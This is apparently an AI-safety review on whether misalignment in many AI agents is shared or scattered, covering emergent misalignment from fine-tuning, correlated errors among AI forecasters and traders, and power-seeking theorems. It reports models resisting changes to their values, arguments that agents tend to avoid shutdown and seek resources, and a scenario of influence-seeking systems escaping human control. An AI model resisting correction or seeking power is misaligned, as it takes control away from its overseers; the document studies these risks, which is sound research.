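Copies of one model can answer differently because language models choose words partly at random. Hägele and colleagues split the copies' error into bias and variance, which shows how much of it is shared. If a question has four options and A is correct, one way to score an answer is to write it as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and measure its squared distance from the list for A.

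| Answers over many runs | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half A, half B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Half A, the rest split evenly between B, C and D | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In a population of copies, squared bias corresponds to squared shift, and variance corresponds to scatter. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a different formula, based on the probabilities a model assigns to each option, but the researchers found similar patterns with squared error and with a right-or-wrong score.

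They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on several kinds of task:

- GPQA and MMLU, which are multiple-choice tests of scientific reasoning and general knowledge.
- SWE-bench, where an agent repairs faults in real software. The researchers recorded which of the software's automatic tests each repair passed, and treated passing all of them as the correct answer.
- A set of safety questions with labelled answers, covering matters such as whether the model would object to being shut down.

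On all of them, the share of error due to variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain some of this. To check, the researchers split repeated attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were much less consistent in their errors, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. The same happened on SWE-bench when they split attempts by the number of actions.

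Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their errors also became more consistent as size increased. On the hardest questions, errors stayed as inconsistent as before or became more so, although this trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so a larger model may be more incoherent than a smaller one even though it has less variance, if its bias has fallen proportionally more.

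This is what happened in an artificial task where small models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance. They learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several attempts reduces the random scatter in a model's answers but not the bias they share. When researchers averaged up to 32 attempts by o4-mini on GPQA, the variance of the averaged answer fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, and the bias didn't change. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average its attempts this way.

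Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In that case, copies of a model would go wrong on long tasks in different ways. The evidence for this is good, but it is limited to models that were at the frontier in the summer of 2025 and to tasks with a known right answer, unlike open-ended tasks such as running a company well.

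The inference from wrong answers to wrong goals is weaker. A model that always wrongly answers B to one chemistry question and D to another has high bias on each, but this doesn't mean it has a goal. A model could also have one fixed bad goal but pursue it so clumsily that every attempt ended differently. Its results would then have high variance, even though every copy had the same goal.

The experiments also leave out a likely source of shared misalignment. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers want. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, since developers do want correct answers to science questions. But if a company rewards its model for pleasing users when it wants honest advice, training pushes every copy toward the same error. Hägele and colleagues expect the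 second part to dominate in such cases, because better training reduces the other errors but not this one.

Finally, the runs were isolated from each other. Agents that can see their peers' answers may converge on one of them, as De Marzo's groups did. Differences between runs would then determine which answer the group settled on, and would not persist as scatter.

### Separate fine-tunings

In the original experiment on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same code as teaching material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone didn't cause it. For shared misalignment, the question is whether copies of a model fine-tuned on different harmful material go wrong in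 the same way.

Fine-tuned versions of one model largely leaned the same way. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba: one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. Nadaf measured how training had changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The three changes scored 0.90 on an index of shared direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. The overlap also affected behaviour. Training on financial advice raised the model's relative preference for bad answers to medical questions, and training on medical advice did the same for financial questions, though less strongly.

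Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the model responsible for the misalignment. They trained versions of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three subjects and ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how much each contributed to the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. If each top five were drawn at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be about 1 in 1,000. Random draws are too weak a baseline, because heads near the point of measurement may rank highly after any fine-tuning, but the overlap is still striking.

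The heads mattered for behaviour too. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each version's top five heads with that of the original model, the rate of misaligned answers changed as follows:

| Training material | Before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
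| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between versions. These tests used only nine prompts, and the researchers found the misaligned direction using sample answers from the medical version alone, which may have made the versions look more alike than they are.

In each paper, all three fine-tuned versions started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of one model's weights. Both papers describe the versions as independently trained, and the training runs were separate, but the shared checkpoint may have determined the direction in advance. The versions therefore aren't independent evidence about AI models in general.

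Nadaf's other results suggest that it did. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing them as cautious. The difference in the model's activations gave a small set of directions that represent the speaker's character. These directions overlapped far more than expected by chance across four unrelated subjects, including computer code.

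Blocking these directions during harmful training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding these directions to the original model, without any harmful training, raised the rate from 0% to as much as 45.4%. Blocking them also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have lost the ability to play any bad character. Even so, the original model apparently already had a way to produce reckless behavior, and all three kinds of training used it.

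This is worse than ordinary shared descent. The formula ρ = s/(s + a) assumes that changes after a lineage splits are unrelated, so separate fine-tuning should only lower the correlation. Here the harmful changes all came after the split but still went the same way, because the parent model made changes in that direction easier. If two companies fine-tuned the same open model on unrelated flawed data, their models could end up with the same misalignment, even if the parent had none.

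Models with different parents might not go the same way. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models on insecure code. In all four, alignment scores given by a judge model fell from around 90 out of 100 to between 42 and 68, so the vulnerability isn't limited to one parent. But these scores measure how far each model moved, not whether the GPT and Qwen models moved in the same direction.

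Costa and Vicente also asked the models to answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. Training on secure code also raised this figure, to 48%. All four models moved towards the ends of the scale. This is a shared change in style but not a shared lean, because the two ends are opposite answers. The differences between characters grew by an average of 70%.

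Models also became less consistent when they answered the same question as the same character. A measure of this consistency fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning itself, with harmful material adding to it somewhat. A single round of harmful training can both push a model's values in one direction and make its copies less consistent with each other.

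### How far to trust the measurements

Errors in measurement can create a common lean or hide one, and random errors hide it. Suppose two models have the same values, but half of the variation in each one's measured scores is noise. The correlation between their scores will be only about 0.5. If the noise falls to a tenth of the variation, the correlation rises to 0.9, although the models' values haven't changed.

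Random noise makes models look less alike, and the weaker models in *Utility Engineering* were less consistent in their choices. Some of the apparent convergence may therefore just be better measurement. But noise can't explain why the most capable models look so similar.

A more specific problem is that a model's answer can depend on the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues asked every question in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picks "A" then appears to choose each outcome half the time, so the method records it as indifferent. This stops the order from creating a false preference, but it also means that models could seem to acquire values as they get larger when they are only losing a habit of picking the first option.

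Wording and context cause more trouble for the survey results. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, backgrounds about social norms significantly changed the models' scores on eight of the ten values, and backgrounds about hierarchy changed six. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while those for benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) hardly changed. This especially weakens the resemblance to the Dynamic Challenger, because power and stimulation are two of the three values that define that type. With different backgrounds, the same models might have been closest to another type.

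The study isn't consistent about power, either. It lists power among the values that prompts can't easily change in Qwen2.5-7B, but also reports that a prompt raised the same model's power score from 0.44 to 0.85. I put little weight on its claims about which values are fixed.

The strong effect of personas in *EigenBench* points the same way.

Asking models to reason before answering had a smaller effect. It changed the average score on every value, but by at most 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models were much further than that from any human group, so the finding that models answer differently from people probably still holds, even if the direction of the difference is uncertain.

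Errors that affect every model equally are harder to notice, and these are the ones that make models falsely appear to lean the same way. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, five language models voted on which of ten values each survey question measures. All five agreed that a question about the importance of friends measures stimulation and conformity. Benevolence, which in Schwartz's theory covers the welfare of people close to us, seems a more natural choice. If so, every model that values friendship gets a higher score for stimulation and appears to value excitement more than it does. The same scoring rules apply to the human answers, so a gap between models and people remains, but it may be attributed to the wrong value. The prompts were also mainly in English, and models might agree less in other languages.

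Answers vary less when a question is repeated in exactly the same words. Costa and Vicente asked GPT-4o each of 3,000 combinations of character and question ten times, at a setting that allows little randomness. Before fine-tuning, its highest and lowest ratings always differed by less than four points on the six-point scale. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports much less stable answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Over half of its questions got different answers across five runs, but the task was to predict emojis. Survey answers therefore seem fairly repeatable, and their main weakness is that they depend on how the question is asked.

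The results on repeated runs depend less on surveys. Longer attempts were also less consistent when measured by whether software passed its tests, which questionnaire wording cannot affect. This is the section's most secure finding, at least for models from 2025.

The fine-tuning results depend on another model to judge which answers are misaligned. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different scores, and it couldn't reproduce the contrast that first defined the effect, in which training on insecure code causes more misalignment than training on the same code presented as educational. It rated 1.8 to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% when the code was presented as educational. Such errors are much too small to explain a fall from 27.7% to zero, so the shared directions do seem to play a role in this model. It is not yet known whether they have counterparts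 in models from other developers.

What a model says it would choose can also differ from what it does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility just over 60% of the time. The utilities therefore predict more than answers of "A" or "B", but this test still measured what models say rather than what they do. Wang and colleagues' finding that models share an avoidance of unwelcome honesty is closer to evidence about actions, because their models had to carry out the tasks they picked. At least one shared lean therefore affects which work models take on.

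## When scattered goals cancel out and when they do not

The argument that scattered misalignment cancels out, with each gambler offset by a timid agent, has four premises:

- The agents' actions add together, so the outcome depends only on their average.
- Departures are symmetric about the target, so an agent is as likely to miss in one direction as in the opposite one.
- The agents have similar power.
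- The departures are independent of one another.

If all four hold, the average departure shrinks towards zero as the population grows, even if no single agent is anywhere near the target.

### How much averaging removes

Let each of N agents depart from the target by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two departures. The variance of the sum contains σ² once for each agent and ρσ² once for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average departure:

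$$\mathrm{Var} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right]$$

If the departures have several dimensions, σ² is the expected squared distance from the target and the formula gives the expected squared shift. It also reproduces the squared shifts in the toy example, which are 0 for the spread population (ρ = −1/3) and 1 for the bunched one (ρ = 1).

As N grows, the second term vanishes but the first doesn't. The variance therefore has a floor of ρσ², however many agents there are. Another way to express this is the effective number of agents, which is how many independent agents would average out equally well:

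$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation ρ | Effective number, N = 10 | Effective number, N = 1,000 | Limit for very large N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand agents average out like about ten, and adding another million would hardly help.

Cancellation can also fail when the departures are independent. If users everywhere reward flattery, the departures are no longer symmetric about the target, and averaging leaves the common part untouched. If one of 1,000 independent agents controls half of the money and the others share the rest equally, the population averages out like only four equal agents. (The effective number is then one divided by the sum of the squared shares.)

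The agents' actions may not add together, either. If each agent manages a different customer's savings, an agent that takes too much risk loses its customer's money, and one that takes too little earns less than it should. The average risk is fine, but that helps neither customer. The harm depends on how far each agent is from the target, which is the same in the spread and bunched populations.

### Correlated errors in forecasting

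AI forecasters show how high ρ can be in practice. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 copies were about as accurate.

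Much of this correlation came from preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers that people or other models rated more highly. In one open model with 70 billion parameters, this training raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.47 to 0.75, while also raising accuracy from 68% to 78%.

Errors were less correlated between different model families (0.40) than between copies of one model (0.68). At those correlations, ten forecasters from different families would be equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and ten copies to 1.4. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. But these were small models answering questions about common misconceptions, which may have led them all to make the same mistakes.

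*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found similar correlations, from 0.53 to 0.69, between GPT-4o, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model. At the average correlation, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, the Llama model was also wrong 77% of the time. Some of this correlation presumably comes from hard questions, which would make unrelated forecasters fail together too.

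Negatively correlated errors don't always cancel out. Begin and colleagues told some agents to bet against the truth, and these malicious agents' errors had a correlation of −0.33 with the honest agents' errors. When half of the agents were malicious, the market's accuracy was only 59.2%, although the variance formula implies that such a mixture should average out very well. Accuracy was low because the malicious agents' errors weren't symmetric about the truth.

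### The market study

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the variance formula to AI traders. It splits each trader's order into a corrective part, which responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. If an asset is worth $120 and sells for $100, the corrective part is the buying that the $20 gap explains. The remainder might be a reaction to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. The remainders cancel across traders if they are independent, but keep moving the price if they are correlated.

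In the first experiment, seven models responded to 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analyst views. The researchers averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, subtracted the corrective part, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010. Their ratio implies a correlation of nearly 0.5, so averaging even an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

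Real orders might be less correlated than this, because each would still contain the random noise that averaging five answers partly removes. The researchers also subtracted only the response to the price gap, so the remainder includes any sensible reaction to trends or analysts that the models share. Ross and colleagues accept that a remainder can come from good reasoning.

More capable pairs of models were more correlated. Average capability and shared provider together explained 48% of the variation in correlation between pairs using one measure of capability and 58% using another. Capability was a significant predictor under both measures, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlation.

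That conclusion needs more data. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they aren't independent observations. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so whichever one the experiment left out, only three pairs could have had the same provider. The capability result agrees with the finding of Mazeika and colleagues that more capable models have more similar preferences, but in both cases noisier answers from weaker models may explain part of the trend. The provider result doesn't contradict the benefit Begin and colleagues found from mixing models, because they compared copies of one model with different models, while Ross and colleagues compared different models from one company with models from several.

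Next, the researchers simulated a market in a single asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through, and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each market contained traders running on one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) and "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely as the researchers replaced more noise traders with AI traders, so the AI traders' agreement improved prices when their shared information was right. Models that traded more aggressively on the gap between the price and the true value produced smaller errors. With only AI traders in the market, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini, 1.69 for Haiku and 2.10 for Sonnet.

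In the last experiment, every agent received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. With only AI traders, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of noise traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value under neutral commentary, but under the false commentary 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

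The researchers imposed this shared misinformation and also instructed the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment shows what happens when all the traders believe the same falsehood, but not how often they would come to believe one. It used only three runs per condition. Every market contained a single model, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture of models would have done better. Mixing models can remove errors that come from one model's training, but not errors that come from news everyone reads. The researchers also varied the share of AI traders but not the size of the population, so the simulations didn't directly test the prediction that the floor remains as N grows.

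Agents can also make the same mistakes without planted comments. *Machine Spirits* (2026) splits the forecasting errors of AI agents in asset markets into a common part and a dispersion part, which correspond to squared shift and scatter. Models that formed price bubbles had average squared errors 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as those of models that didn't. During bubbles, the agents tended to settle on the same mistaken strategy, but copies of the same model still made noticeably different forecasts.

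### Opposed goals and unrelated goals

The honest agents in these studies were all trying to do the same task, and their departures were mistakes. Misaligned agents may instead have different final goals (things they want for their own sake).

If one agent wants a reservoir full and another wants it empty, each undoes the other's work, and the water level may end up about right. But if one agent wants to grow as many roses as possible and another wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible, neither undoes the other's work. Both use land, electricity and money, which leaves less for everyone else.

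Goals drawn at random are usually unrelated rather than opposed. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. With 100 dimensions, the cosine is typically within about 0.1 of zero, so almost every pair is close to a right angle. If people's values have many dimensions, an agent that wants the wrong thing will rarely meet another that wants the exact opposite.

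By the variance formula, the average of many unrelated departures still shrinks as N grows, but that average is the total divided by N. Dividing by N is right for the simulated market, where the price moves by the traders' net orders divided by the number of traders, so each new trader dilutes the others. When agents each bring their own computers and bank accounts, the total matters instead. A hundred independent departures of size 1 have a typical average of 0.1 but a typical total of 10. The total grows as agents are added, though more slowly than their number. If each agent also does a unit of useful work, the total departure is small compared with the hundred units of work, but this is reassuring only if the useful work can make up for the harm.

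*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the best case for goals cancelling out. Its example is a doctor who consults several AI models, each with the goal of helping patients recover but also a bias towards its sponsor's drugs. Suppose three companies each sponsor one model, and each model values a prescription at its health benefit, plus a bonus of 3 if the model's sponsor made the drug. Averaged over the three models, the value of every prescription is its health benefit plus 1, so the average ranks prescriptions exactly as the doctor would, although each model is biased.

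The general condition for scattered goals to cancel out is that some weighted average of the models' utilities is close to the user's, up to a constant. The spread population in the toy example meets a version of this condition, because its four agents surround the target. In the bunched population, every mixture of the agents is still at (1,0).

Competition between the companies can serve the user well even if she doesn't calculate the average. In one version of the model, each company commits to how its AI will behave, and the user tests them all and picks the one that serves her best. Suppose the winner serves her much worse than a perfectly aligned AI would. She would gain from a switch to perfectly aligned behaviour. Because her utility is roughly a weighted average of the companies' utilities, at least one company must gain too. That company could offer the aligned behaviour and win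 her business, so the original situation wasn't stable. In any stable situation, the user does almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI.

To test whether such averages exist, Collina and colleagues gave a language model a prompt describing a "human" set of values, then made 100 variants by rewording the prompt. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best weighted average of the variants was much closer to the original than the best single variant was. They found the same with film ratings and real opinion polls. However, the reworded prompts were all versions of the same prompt, so the design nearly guaranteed the symmetry premise. No weighting would remove a flaw that all the models shared, such as a tendency to prescribe too many drugs of every brand.

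The result also depends on the user keeping control, meaning that the AI systems can affect the world only by talking to her and she can ignore any of them. A rose-growing agent with its own money doesn't need to win her business, so this kind of competition wouldn't restrain it.

### What conflict costs

Even opposed agents can do a lot of damage. In a standard economic model of contests, each of n agents decides how much to spend on winning a prize worth V, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. An agent that spends x while its rivals spend Y in total gains

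$$V\frac{x}{x+Y} - x$$

When n agents compete for a prize worth V and each makes its best choice given the others' choices, each spends V(n − 1)/n². Two agents together spend half the prize's value, and ten spend 90%. Their efforts cancel in that no agent gains an advantage, but the resources they spent are lost. Agents that can bargain might divide the prize instead and avoid most of this loss.

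Ross and colleagues give a hypothetical example from American medical billing, with no experiment behind it. Hospitals use AI agents to write up treatment in ways that maximise payment, and insurers use AI agents to find reasons to refuse claims. Each side learns from the other's behaviour, so hospitals' agents may exploit ambiguous rules more skilfully while insurers' agents refuse more claims, including valid ones. Payments might still be roughly right on average, but rising administrative costs on both sides could waste a lot of money, and a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim gains nothing from another patient's inflated bill.

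Agents can end up in conflict even when their goals aren't opposed. *Summary of the sequence*, an overview of experiments with simulated learning agents, reports that two agents with unrelated final goals tended to compete unless the experimenters deliberately aligned those goals. For example, growing roses and computing digits of π both require electricity, and whichever agent controls the supply has less reason to share it.

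### Common means to different ends

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants as a means to something else. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, because resources such as money and computing power help with almost any project. Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2014, that an advanced AI would probably want to survive, keep its current goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its final goal was.

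If they are right, agents with scattered goals can still push in the same direction. The toy example can show this with a third axis, which measures how far an agent goes beyond its developers' intentions in acquiring resources. If all four agents in the spread population are at 0.5 on this axis, their average becomes (0, 0, 0.5). Their differences over flattery and risk still cancel, but their shared tendency to acquire resources does not.

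Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state. For example, the agent might be able to go left, where it can settle in either of two states, or right, where it can settle in any of three. If a set of rewards makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the two left-hand states with those of two right-hand states makes going right better. Each set of rewards that favours left can therefore be paired with its own set that favours right, so at least half of all sets favour right or are indifferent.

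The same reasoning applies to shutdown, which the model treats as a state the agent can never leave. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can settle in any of 100 states, one of which is shutdown. If its rewards for those states are independent draws from one distribution, shutdown is the best state only 1% of the time. Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power by how well it can do on average across many possible goals. If rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is ½ with one option, ⅔ for the best of two and ¾ for the best of three, so an agent with more options has more power.

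The theorems cover agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Neither result shows that agents will take resources from others; Turner and colleagues only conjecture that they will. In these results, "most goals" means most of the ways to rearrange a set of rewards. Training doesn't pick rewards by shuffling them, so the goals of real systems could be among the exceptions.

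### Gallow's reply

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to an AI if it had them from the claim that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes a lot of time and will probably fail. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a carton of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, draws the same distinction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one, so the prediction of catastrophe requires an AI that would accept humanity's disempowerment in order to gain power.

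Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational AI, named Sia, would do if we knew nothing about her desires. He gives each possible world a random score for how much Sia wants it. The scores are independent, and their distributions are symmetric around the same average. Sia also cares about how things happen, so gaining wealth and then growing roses counts as a different world from growing roses straight away.

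With only two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings her enormous resources. With more than two, Gallow finds three biases:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results, if her scores follow a bell curve. An action that leads to one certain world has a wider range of possible values than a gamble over many worlds, whose scores partly average out. It is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst.
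- She tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. Keeping them gives her the better of two random scores and changing them gives her one, so she keeps them two times out of three.
- She tends to choose actions that lead to more choices. If she can take today's prize or wait for nine others, and cares only about which prize she gets, today's is the best only one time in ten.

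None of these is a bias towards acquiring resources, and the last isn't a bias towards survival either. For example, suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. More plans begin with roulette, so random desires usually favour it. Gallow concludes that the biases give at most weak support to the idea that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default.

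The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that the scores are independent. An agent that wants roses will like nearly every world with many roses in it, and land is useful because it helps the agent reach any of those worlds. If each world's score is unrelated to the scores of similar worlds, the agent has no broad aims that a resource could serve. Independence therefore comes close to ruling out the kind of goal that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. Gallow has answered critics of his assumptions by asking which probability distribution over desires they would use instead. That is a fair question, and it also applies to the theorems of Turner and colleagues.

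Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards preserving desires, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. It argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

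Gallow also stresses that being more likely to do something is different from being likely to do it. If Sia is 38% likely to choose one of three options, she still probably won't choose it. This is a good reply to predictions about a single superintelligence, but a weaker one to predictions about a large population, because averaging doesn't remove a small bias that all the agents share. Suppose each agent has an independent random departure of typical size 1 and a shared push of 0.1. Averaged over 100 agents, the random departures shrink to about 0.1, the same size as the push. Averaged over 10,000 agents, they shrink to about 0.01, a tenth of the push.

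Cancellation can therefore fail even if instrumental convergence is weak. This needn't be a disaster, since the common push is only 0.1 per agent and may be towards something harmless, such as predictable outcomes. But Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to have their values changed, the bias Gallow's argument would lead us to expect. The models' training could also explain this bias, but whatever its cause, it would make a population's other departures harder to correct.

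## How correlation changes the risk of many systems failing together

Suppose people use 1,000 AI agents, each with a 1% chance of being misaligned. The expected number of misaligned agents is 10, no matter how the failures are related. The correlation between failures determines how far the actual number is likely to be from 10.

If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1% chance of being misaligned, usually between 4 and 16 of them are misaligned. The chance that at least one is misaligned is $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or about 99.996%, and the chance that at least half are is less than 1 in $10^{700}$. If the agents are instead exact copies with identical values, there is a 99% chance that none is misaligned and a 1% chance that all of them are.

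Real populations probably fall in between. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a common flaw that misaligns every agent, such as an error in data that all developers use. If the flaw is absent, each agent has an independent chance of about 0.9%, which keeps its total risk at 1%. The correlation ρ between any two agents' failures is then about 0.1. Even with this small shared risk, at least one agent is almost certainly misaligned, and there is a 0.1% chance that all of them are.

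These risks depend on more than ρ. Suppose that instead of a single common flaw, the rate of misalignment varies gradually with how carefully developers train their models. Most populations would have a rate near zero, and a few would have a rate of 10% or more. If the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.09 and 8.91, the average is still 1% and ρ is still 0.1, but the other risks are quite different.

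| How the failures are related | ρ | At least 1 agent misaligned | At least 500 misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 99.996% | Practically 0 |
| Gradually varying rate | 0.1 | 35% | 0.005% |
| Small chance of a common flaw | 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.1% |
| Fully shared | 1 | 1% | 1% |

Which row is worst depends on how harm grows with the number of misaligned agents. If each agent does the same damage, such as overcharging one customer, the expected harm is the same in every row. A company could still reasonably prefer independent failures, since it can budget for about ten overcharged customers but might not survive a thousand. If the harm grows with the square of the number of misaligned agents, because their mistakes make each other worse, the expected harm is about 110 units when failures are independent and 10,000 when they are fully shared.

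Some harms happen only if enough agents are misaligned. In this example, a harm that needs 18 or fewer misaligned agents is more likely when failures are independent, and one that needs 19 or more is more likely when failures are fully shared. Shared misalignment is therefore the greater danger for any harm that needs at least 2% of the population to be misaligned.

### When one agent is enough

If a single misaligned agent could cause a catastrophe, the risk is nearly 100% when agents are misaligned independently, compared with 1% when they all share one model. But if developers replace the shared model every year and each new one has its own 1% chance of being misaligned, the total risk passes 50% after 69 models.

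*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar problem among well-meaning people. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing dangerous research, and each separately estimates whether it would do more good than harm. The action happens if even one of them takes it, so whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate.

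Suppose an action's true value is −1, and each person's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A person who acts whenever their estimate is positive will take this harmful action 16% of the time. If five people make independent estimates, the chance that at least one of them acts is 58%. If all five share the same error, the chance stays at 16%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should be less willing to act alone and could, for instance, follow a majority vote. The chance that at least three of the five favour the harmful action is 3% if their errors are independent. If their errors are identical, the vote doesn't help and the chance is still 16%.

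Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of being misaligned and a dangerous action needs approval from two randomly chosen agents. The chance that both are misaligned is about 0.01% when failures are independent and 1% when they are fully shared. Independence therefore makes the approval rule safer, even though it is dangerous when any agent can act alone. The rule protects only if misaligned agents can't get around it.

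### When harm needs many agents

Some disasters happen only if many systems fail at once. *What Failure Looks Like* (Christiano, 2019) describes one in which society depends on automated systems that behave well under normal conditions. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster then pushes a few of them outside the conditions they were trained for. Their failures make conditions stranger for the other systems, which also begin to fail, until people can no longer recover control. Some systems in this scenario seek influence and have behaved well only because it served that goal.

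Agents with different goals can still fail together like this if the same occasions make them all more likely to fail. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents has a 0.4% chance of failing on an ordinary day and a 60% chance on a crisis day, and one day in a hundred is a crisis. Each agent's average chance of failing is still about 1%. But about 600 agents fail on each crisis day, even if 1,000 different teams built them and each agent fails independently of the others on any given day.

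The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, uses the term "monoculture collapse" for joint failures among agents built on similar models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) lists it among six ways a group of agents within one organisation can fail, even if each agent seems safe when tested alone. The crisis example shows that using different models may not be enough to prevent such failures.

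### Why separately built systems fail together

Engineers have studied this problem for decades in N-version programming, where several teams independently write the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. The vote should remove most errors if the versions fail independently, but Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why the versions generally don't fail that way.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

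$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

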